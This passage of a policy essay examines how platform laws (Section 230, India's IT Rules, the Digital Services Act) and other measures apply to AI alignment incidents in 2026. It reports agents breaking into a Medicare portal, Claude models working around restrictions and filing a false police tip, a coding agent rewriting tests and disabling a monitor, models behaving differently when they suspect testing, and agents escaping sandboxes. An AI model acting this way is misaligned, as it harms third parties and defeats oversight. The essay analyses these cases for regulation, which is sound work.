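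Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, defended the change to criminal law with a comparison to a gun, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed offence resembles one that Australia has had since 2024 for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. A company can defend itself against that charge by proving that it had adequate procedures. Neither the gun comparison nor the bribery offence comes from the law on user posts.

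The offence would remove a serious obstacle in the Medicare case, the need to prove that someone at OpenAI meant the agent to break in. The dispute would be over whether the company had taken reasonable steps. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, and a court could ask why these were not in place in June.

The reporting duty can make a company that searches for incidents look less safe than one that doesn't, and the offence doesn't fix this. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching some 50 petabytes of records with the help of its own models. A competitor that spent nothing on such a search would have far less to report. Independent checks could correct for this if the checkers are good enough, which is why the Australian Computer Society,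 a professional body, asked where the government would find them.

### No user to suspend

In most disputes about platforms, someone outside the company has done something wrong. In its notice about Grok, India told X to suspend the users responsible, and a platform can close a fraudster's account. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its own Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during the company's evaluations and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

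No customer had made a malicious request, so closing accounts would have achieved nothing. Screening requests more carefully would not have helped much either, because an innocent task can lead to the problem. A filter trained to recognise dangerous requests should let the question about skin medicines through, for example, and a developer who blocked questions like it would have a useless research tool.

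One of Anthropic's cases does involve an item of content. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police ran the service that received the tip, and the model acted as a user. Platform law would mainly concern the police department's responsibility for the tip. Ordinary moderation handled the tip adequately, since it ended up marked as spam. But it took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", and discarding the tip did not change the model that wrote it.

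Even when no third party has done anything wrong, the developer can be at fault. Anthropic chose the tasks and the internet connection, and it could have been careless about either. That possibility supports rules on how a company supervises its own systems. Content moderation rules offer little guidance for writing them, because they mostly cover how a company supervises other people.

### No public service

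The heaviest duties in Indian and EU platform law depend on how many users a service has, and OpenAI's experimental model had no public users when it entered the Medicare portal.

Some platform-style rules apply before a product reaches the public, such as the advance risk assessments in the Digital Services Act and California's Adam's Law, but each of these duties is tied to a launch. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that breached the portal, so these rules would never have required an assessment of it. Even if a company plans to sell a model, an assessment in the last week before release would come too late to prevent harm during training.

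The EU's AI Act goes further, and its Code of Practice covers loss of control. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. When developers assess a model they sell, they must consider how risks arise during development. A model that stays in the laboratory may never come under those duties.

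Research exemptions have a sensible purpose. Universities and small companies train many models that could not hurt anyone, and treating every training run as a product launch would overload them with paperwork. A rule could avoid this by basing supervision on what a system can access. A model on an isolated computer would need little supervision, but one that can run code and use the live internet can affect strangers on its first day of training, as this one did. Legislators could set that threshold without knowing how many people will eventually use the product.

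Harm can also remain inside the company. Suppose the coding agent that rewrote its tests also maintains the software its developer uses to monitor other models. To finish a task, the agent disables a check that keeps failing. No one outside the company is harmed or could complain, but the company now supervises its next model less well than its staff believe.

British legislators have noticed this gap. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten weaknesses in the country's framework for AI safety. They include insufficient control over "internal pre-release deployment, training and containment", no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. The committee pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is not a regulator, and that companies' voluntary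 cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release.

### No visible sign

An auditor of a social network's complaint system can usually assume that it works the same way during the audit as on any other day, but an AI model may not. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee and that one of them usually considered whether it was being tested.

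A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. If it does, the effect on an audit can be large. Imagine an agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks when it has no suspicion of a test, and never when it has one. It is suspicious in 90% of the auditor's tasks but in only 5% of real ones. The two rates of misconduct are then:

in the audit: 10% × 2% = 0.2%

in real use: 95% × 2% = 1.9%

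The auditor would report about a tenth of the true rate even if it made no mistakes. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The numbers are invented, but the same error could affect any duty that relies on test results from a company or a regulator, including results from the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act and from Ofcom's test accounts on X.

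Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. The equivalent for AI is to examine records of what agents do in ordinary work, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose and left evidence that investigators could find, while a model might learn in training to behave differently under test without anybody at the company intending it or knowing about it.

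Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is useful here because it lets the European Commission demand internal data, so officials need not rely on what they can see from outside. But that power is meant for checking compliance with the Act's own duties, and the most important records may come from a model that no public service has used.

### The breach under the three platform laws

Suppose the same agent had broken into a similar government portal in the United States, India or the EU during the same kind of training run. The table applies the elements each platform law requires to those facts.

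| Element | Section 230 | India's Section 79 and IT Rules | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A covered service or person | Arguably present, because the law also protects users of an online service and OpenAI was using the portal | Missing: an intermediary handles records for somebody else, and this agent was working for OpenAI | Probably missing: the designation covers ChatGPT, and this was an unreleased model |
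| Material from a third party | Missing: OpenAI's own agent sent the commands | Missing | Missing, so the liability exemptions are irrelevant; the risk duties do not need it |
| A member of the public using the service | Not required | Missing: the duties concern what users post or create | Missing: only OpenAI was running the model |
| An event that brings the law into play | Missing: a claim about hacking does not treat OpenAI as a publisher | Missing: there is no post to complain about or order removed | Missing: no yearly assessment or new public feature was involved |
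| Result | No immunity, and no duty | No duty under the Rules, and no immunity at stake | No duty to assess this model or report the breach |

Where an element is marked "missing" in the Section 230 column, the portal owner's claim can go ahead. In the Indian and European columns, a missing element means that a duty never arises, so the real gaps are in those columns.

OpenAI's position is least secure under the Digital Services Act. The company said that it sets research tasks to make its models more useful to people, and ChatGPT's search function also does web research, so a regulator could call the training run a "related system" under Article 34. That argument seems strained for a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It would be much stronger if the public version of ChatGPT broke into a hospital's website to answer a user's question, because the danger would come from the functioning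 of a designated service and could threaten public security, which Article 34 names. Platform-style duties therefore leave a narrower gap for agents on sale to the public than the Medicare case suggests.

### Other laws that might apply

India's Information Technology Act covers hacking as well as platforms, so officials there are not limited to platform law. Under Section 43, a person who gets into a computer without the owner's permission can owe compensation, and Section 66 makes this a crime if the person acted dishonestly or fraudulently. Directions that the government issued under the same Act in 2022 require companies to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them. As worded, they might apply to a developer that discovers its own agent's break-in. There is no reason to think that a cybersecurity official would miss these provisions by looking only at the IT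 Rules.

Computer-crime law is also hard to apply because it requires a particular state of mind. Australia's Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data if a person intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. OpenAI says it did neither and learned of the access about two months later. The Code also attributes the acts of employees and agents to a company, but "agent" there presumably means a person, and software doesn't qualify just because engineers call it an agent. Paul Ohm had warned US senators of the same problem with intent in American hacking law.

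Some Australian specialists still wanted a prosecution (Information Age, *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). In October the government was considering whether the breach had broken any law. On 10 November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically committed a crime, and he did not answer directly. The promise he made in September of legal consequences now looks hard to keep under the old law, which would explain why his ministers wanted a new offence.

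Privacy law is of little use in this case because the agent apparently opened no individual's records. A negligence claim would require proof of damage, and the main loss seems to have been the time public servants spent investigating. Both would matter if an agent copied patients' files or shut down a hospital's computers.

Existing duties to report breaches are also limited because they generally fall on the organisation whose systems or data are affected, on the assumption that it will notice, and Services Australia did not. The last of platform law's four assumptions, that the harm is visible afterwards, therefore also weakens laws unrelated to online content.

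### What officials had noticed

These gaps are poor evidence that the platform frame keeps the officials who rely on it from noticing agents and undeployed models, because officials may know about things a statute omits. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 and could hardly have mentioned AI agents. Ofcom's staff knew about the standalone Grok service even though their Act did not cover it.

Officials' statements about agents count against the strong claim. Australian officials used the word "mis-aligned" in the first formal document they published about the Medicare breach. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, began with deepfakes and nudification tools, the subjects most familiar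 from platform disputes. He then treated autonomous agents as a separate problem with its own remedies, including a specialist team for major incidents and possible changes to a cybersecurity bill.

These statements came after the hacks, but some officials had identified the risk of losing control of AI well before the breach. Biden's executive order mentioned evasion of human control in 2023, and India's committee listed loss of control in 2025. Officials were slower to act on agents, and might have acted sooner if they had spent less time on posts. No Australian minister proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for AI before there was a failure, and PM&C concedes that such incidents "were warnings months ago".

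India's experience supports a more modest version of the claim, since its next binding rules dealt with deepfakes even though its officials already knew about loss of control. Platform disputes may have affected which known risks officials dealt with first, because the rules, staff and complainants were already there. But by then deepfakes had thousands of identifiable victims and runaway agents had very few, so a government with no history of fighting platforms might have chosen the same order.

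An older way of thinking from cybersecurity, not platform regulation, delayed Canberra's recognition of the Medicare breach. OpenAI emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for software flaws, and the staff who read it checked, as usual, whether the flaw was real. Services Australia's head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nothing until nine days after the email arrived. PM&C found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious cyber activity, not for identifying an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether the event was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

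That finding is the best available evidence of a government missing an alignment problem because of how it framed the issue. The flaw in the server was real and needed fixing, just as a harmful post needs removing, but for several days it drew attention away from the model that had searched for it.

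## Where governments set platform law aside

Australian officials at first handled the Medicare breach as a software flaw out of habit, but officials elsewhere have deliberately treated advanced AI as a security problem. Britain gave the testing of powerful models to a separate organisation in 2023. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to restrict two models, and several American states now regulate the companies that build the largest ones. If platform regulation determined how officials understand alignment, such measures should be rare or should work like takedown rules.

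### Britain's institute gives up bias and misinformation

The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, according to Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*. A week later, Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute. Ministers had just finished deciding how Ofcom should supervise platforms, and they could have given it advanced AI as well. Instead they set up a research body with no regulatory powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave four subjects for its first tests:

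- abilities that could help malicious users, with examples from chemical weapons to "large-scale disinformation campaigns";
- effects on society, including manipulation, biased answers and damage to democracy;
- how easily people can break a system's safeguards;
- loss of control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

The platform fights influenced the first two. The department suggested research into the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants, a worry that began with social media feeds. But loss of control was on the list from the start. In its launch announcement, the UK government described risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

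On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Neither statement fits the 2023 plan well, since that plan had made effects on society one of its four priorities.

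The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted one critic, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Another critic, the American AI Now Institute, saw the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI.

Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that other teams in his department would now deal with bias, while the institute would study the most serious risks. He warned that these might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute therefore no longer handled the subjects that cause the most argument on social networks, but it continued to work on the part of alignment that platform law does not cover.

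It also kept one subject that platform regulators know well. A new criminal misuse team would study how offenders use AI to make child sexual abuse images. This is a content problem, but hardly anyone thinks such images should be legal, whereas people often disagree about bias and misinformation. Kyle seems to have decided what to keep based more on whether a subject was disputed than on whether it concerned content or behaviour.

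### Escape or reaction?

The timing suggests that Kyle was reacting to the United States' fight over platform regulation. Three days before his announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that American AI would not become a tool for censorship, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on the same day that Vance, also speaking there, accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing free speech. Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle had struck "a very similar note" to the Trump administration's on avoiding excessive caution about AI.

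The wording is further evidence. The 2023 plan mentioned bias and disinformation but proposed no work on freedom of speech. A minister has little reason to promise that a testing laboratory will leave free speech alone unless he expects someone to suspect that it won't. In February 2025, the people most likely to suspect this were in Washington, where House Republican staff had portrayed the American institute's tests as speech control two months earlier.

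However, the announcement looks more like a reaction to Washington than the institute's work does. The institute had planned to test for weapons knowledge and loss of control since 2023, when no American official was complaining about it. Kyle also had a domestic reason to avoid the word "safety", because he was promoting AI as a source of growth, and in his Munich speech he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Britain also continued to regulate platforms, and Ofcom began enforcing the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content a month later. The platform fights probably influenced which subjects the institute gave up, but had little to do with those it kept.

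### Security in one department, content in another

From 2023 to 2026 the same British department was responsible for the institute and online safety. If organisations pass on their habits, the institute could easily have become a kind of platform regulator, but it did not. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke the department up. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute went to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, while online safety and misinformation went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports criticism of the upheaval but suggests that people who work on online safety may welcome it, because seven departments had previously shared that subject.

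Statements by two ministers in September showed the result. On 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about the summer's incidents with AI agents. In one, an agent had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In another, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through a channel nobody had intended them to have. The AI Security Institute had also had an incident during testing. Narayan's remedies came from cybersecurity: guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, possible changes to cyber standards, and a government team to respond to incidents with agents.

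The next day Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, promised a law to make large technology companies build protections against nude images into children's phones and tablets. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) lists artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as the next item in the Commons. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government declined, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The Online Safety Act offers no model for banning the development of a technology, so even the government's critics were looking outside platform law.

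Treating the problem as one of cybersecurity also narrows it. Narayan wrote that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He may be right, but containing an agent does not explain why it tried to get out, and better containment would not make an agent follow instructions while operating within the limits its developer set.

### British chatbot rules in December 2026

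The department responsible for online content still oversees chatbots. The gap that stopped Ofcom from investigating the standalone Grok service remains open, but the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives the government the power to close it. On 8 December, ministers opened a consultation on how to use that power. It closes on 26 January 2027, and they plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

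*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) proposes requiring providers of standalone chatbots to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content, such as encouragement to suicide, and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom would be able to fine providers that failed to do so, as it can already fine platforms.

The department is also asking about "tools that act on a user's behalf", which are agents. Platform law may therefore soon cover some of the products that Narayan treats as a security matter. But it would cover them only for illegal content, so it would not apply to the coding agent that rewrote its tests.

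### The order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers access to advanced models and contains nothing about content. Officials measure models' hacking abilities with a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

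The most surprising agency in the order is CISA, the cybersecurity agency that Republicans on a Senate committee had called an "unaccountable censorship agency". Less than three months earlier, the administration had settled the *Murthy* case on terms that restricted CISA's dealings with social media companies. Trump still gave the agency a role in designing the framework and deciding which models to cover. His officials evidently did not think CISA's past involvement with social media posts disqualified it from work on hacking.

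The order is also narrow because a model that deceived its developers but hacked poorly would fall below the threshold, so officials could miss a badly misaligned model. Platform law has many faults, but companies can read it, whereas outsiders cannot check how this threshold works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished the framework in August without publishing it. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether developers who join may share their models with foreign governments.

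### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after the order, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

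Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays reports that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5, and he withdrew the controls at the end of the month. Fable 5 was available again worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

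Stopping people from bypassing a model's safeguards to get answers its developer meant it to refuse is the part of alignment that most resembles content moderation. Lutnick restricted who could use the models at all, whereas an official who thought of chatbots as platforms would have asked for a better filter. He had complained about censorship when he renamed the American institute in 2025, but when he lifted the controls a year later, he referred to "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The term comes from weapons exports, where diversion means that a product reaches a forbidden user.

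Export law fitted the case badly. Mayer Brown notes that the department had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of software is not an export, and that a bill in Congress would grant the power Lutnick assumed he had. Another difficulty, raised in an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, is that a chatbot's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the department has said that potential access alone is not a release. One of Lutnick's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

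So Lutnick stretched an old statute, much as Ofcom or the Indian ministry might, though his was about dangerous goods. He may have had other motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the two argued over military contracts, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the letter mainly continued that feud. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes a broader pattern, in which Trump's officials prefer wide discretion to ordinary rules.

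The feud can't be the whole explanation. On the day of Lutnick's exemption, another AI developer announced that it was limiting the release of its new models at the government's request. Because that was a request and not an order, Anthropic may still have been treated more harshly than a friendlier company would have been. Trump had called Anthropic a "woke company", so old arguments about speech may have made officials readier to punish it, but those arguments don't explain why officials worried about hacking.

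### State laws on frontier developers

Lutnick needed something that would work the same day. State legislators had time to design a law, so their choices reveal more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes dangers from information that people could easily find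 elsewhere.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027.

| Measure | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Hacking ability, on a classified test | Voluntary government access before release |
| Export-control letter, June 2026 | The Commerce Department's judgement of two named models | A licence for any foreign person's access |
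| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | A published framework, transparency reports, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in revenue | A published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

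No entry in the middle column is a piece of content or a user count. Legislators also chose unfamiliar supervisors. In California, developers report incidents to the state's emergency services office, and New York put its new AI office inside its financial regulator.

The duties in the right-hand column look more familiar, because governments have already used published policies, transparency reports and yearly audits to regulate platforms. In 2022, California ordered social media companies with at least $100 million in revenue to publish their terms of service and report twice a year on how they handled hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express opinions about disputed categories of speech. SB 53 also makes companies publish their views, but on subjects such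 as biological weapons, where a state can more easily defend the requirement.

SB 53 drew on voluntary company policies as well as platform law. Anthropic had published a policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised governments similar documents in May 2024. SB 53 partly turns that practice into law. Its main weakness is that companies choose the standards they then have to follow. This could have come from the voluntary policies or from the Digital Services Act, which gives platforms much the same freedom.

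SB 53 goes further than any platform law on hidden behaviour. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that it gets around their oversight, and send the state summaries of the results. They must also report a model that deceives them to defeat their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Other reportable incidents generally require an injury, a death or an actual catastrophe. SB 53 has the best of these rules on misalignment, but they would probably not cover the best-documented case of it, in which an agent broke into the Medicare portal without hurting or deceiving anyone.

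### China's content-first path

China began by treating generative AI much like an online platform. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices internet content, issued the country's main rules on generative AI together with six other bodies, and they have been in force since August 2023. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt models that stay in the laboratory. A provider has the legal responsibilities of a producer of online content. This settles whether the provider counts as the author of its model's output, a question American courts are still considering. If the model generates unlawful material, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, and correct the fault by means such as retraining.

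Later, in September 2024, a national standards committee's safety framework included the danger that AI might escape human control. A second version covered it at greater length a year later. Both versions were advisory, unlike the content rules, which were binding.

Institutions seem to explain this order best, since the agency that already had powers over online speech wrote the first rules and used the methods it knew. But a government that censors newspapers and books would have wanted control over what chatbots tell people even if that agency had never existed. China also shows that content regulators can come to worry about other things, though its regulators took longer than Britain's.

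### Likeness, convenience and other histories

Britain's case best fits the explanation that officials use platform rules when a problem really resembles those on platforms. Ministers applied online-safety law to chatbots that produce illegal material and turned to security specialists when agents broke out of their tests. The same government took both approaches between September and December 2026, so differences in national history can't explain the contrast. The proposal to cover agents under the Online Safety Act fits only slightly less well, because agents can also produce illegal images.

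The export-control letter is better evidence that officials use whatever law is convenient, because Lutnick used the law that was available and it plainly did not fit. But histories other than platform regulation also matter here, since an official has to think of a model as something like a weapon before he thinks of export law, and no dispute over posts would have suggested that. The state laws are stronger evidence for the influence of other histories, because legislators could have followed Section 230 or its critics but based their laws on computing power, revenue and incidents. They mostly borrowed disclosure methods from platform law, and regulators of banks and listed companies had used those long before Facebook.

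These cases are biased evidence because security officials already handled hacking and biological weapons, and would have claimed them whatever had happened on social networks. A model that misleads its own users or quietly favours its developer is a harder test. Such a model would not have triggered Trump's order or Lutnick's letter. Britain's proposals would cover it only if its output was illegal, and SB 53 would cover it only if it could lead to a catastrophe.
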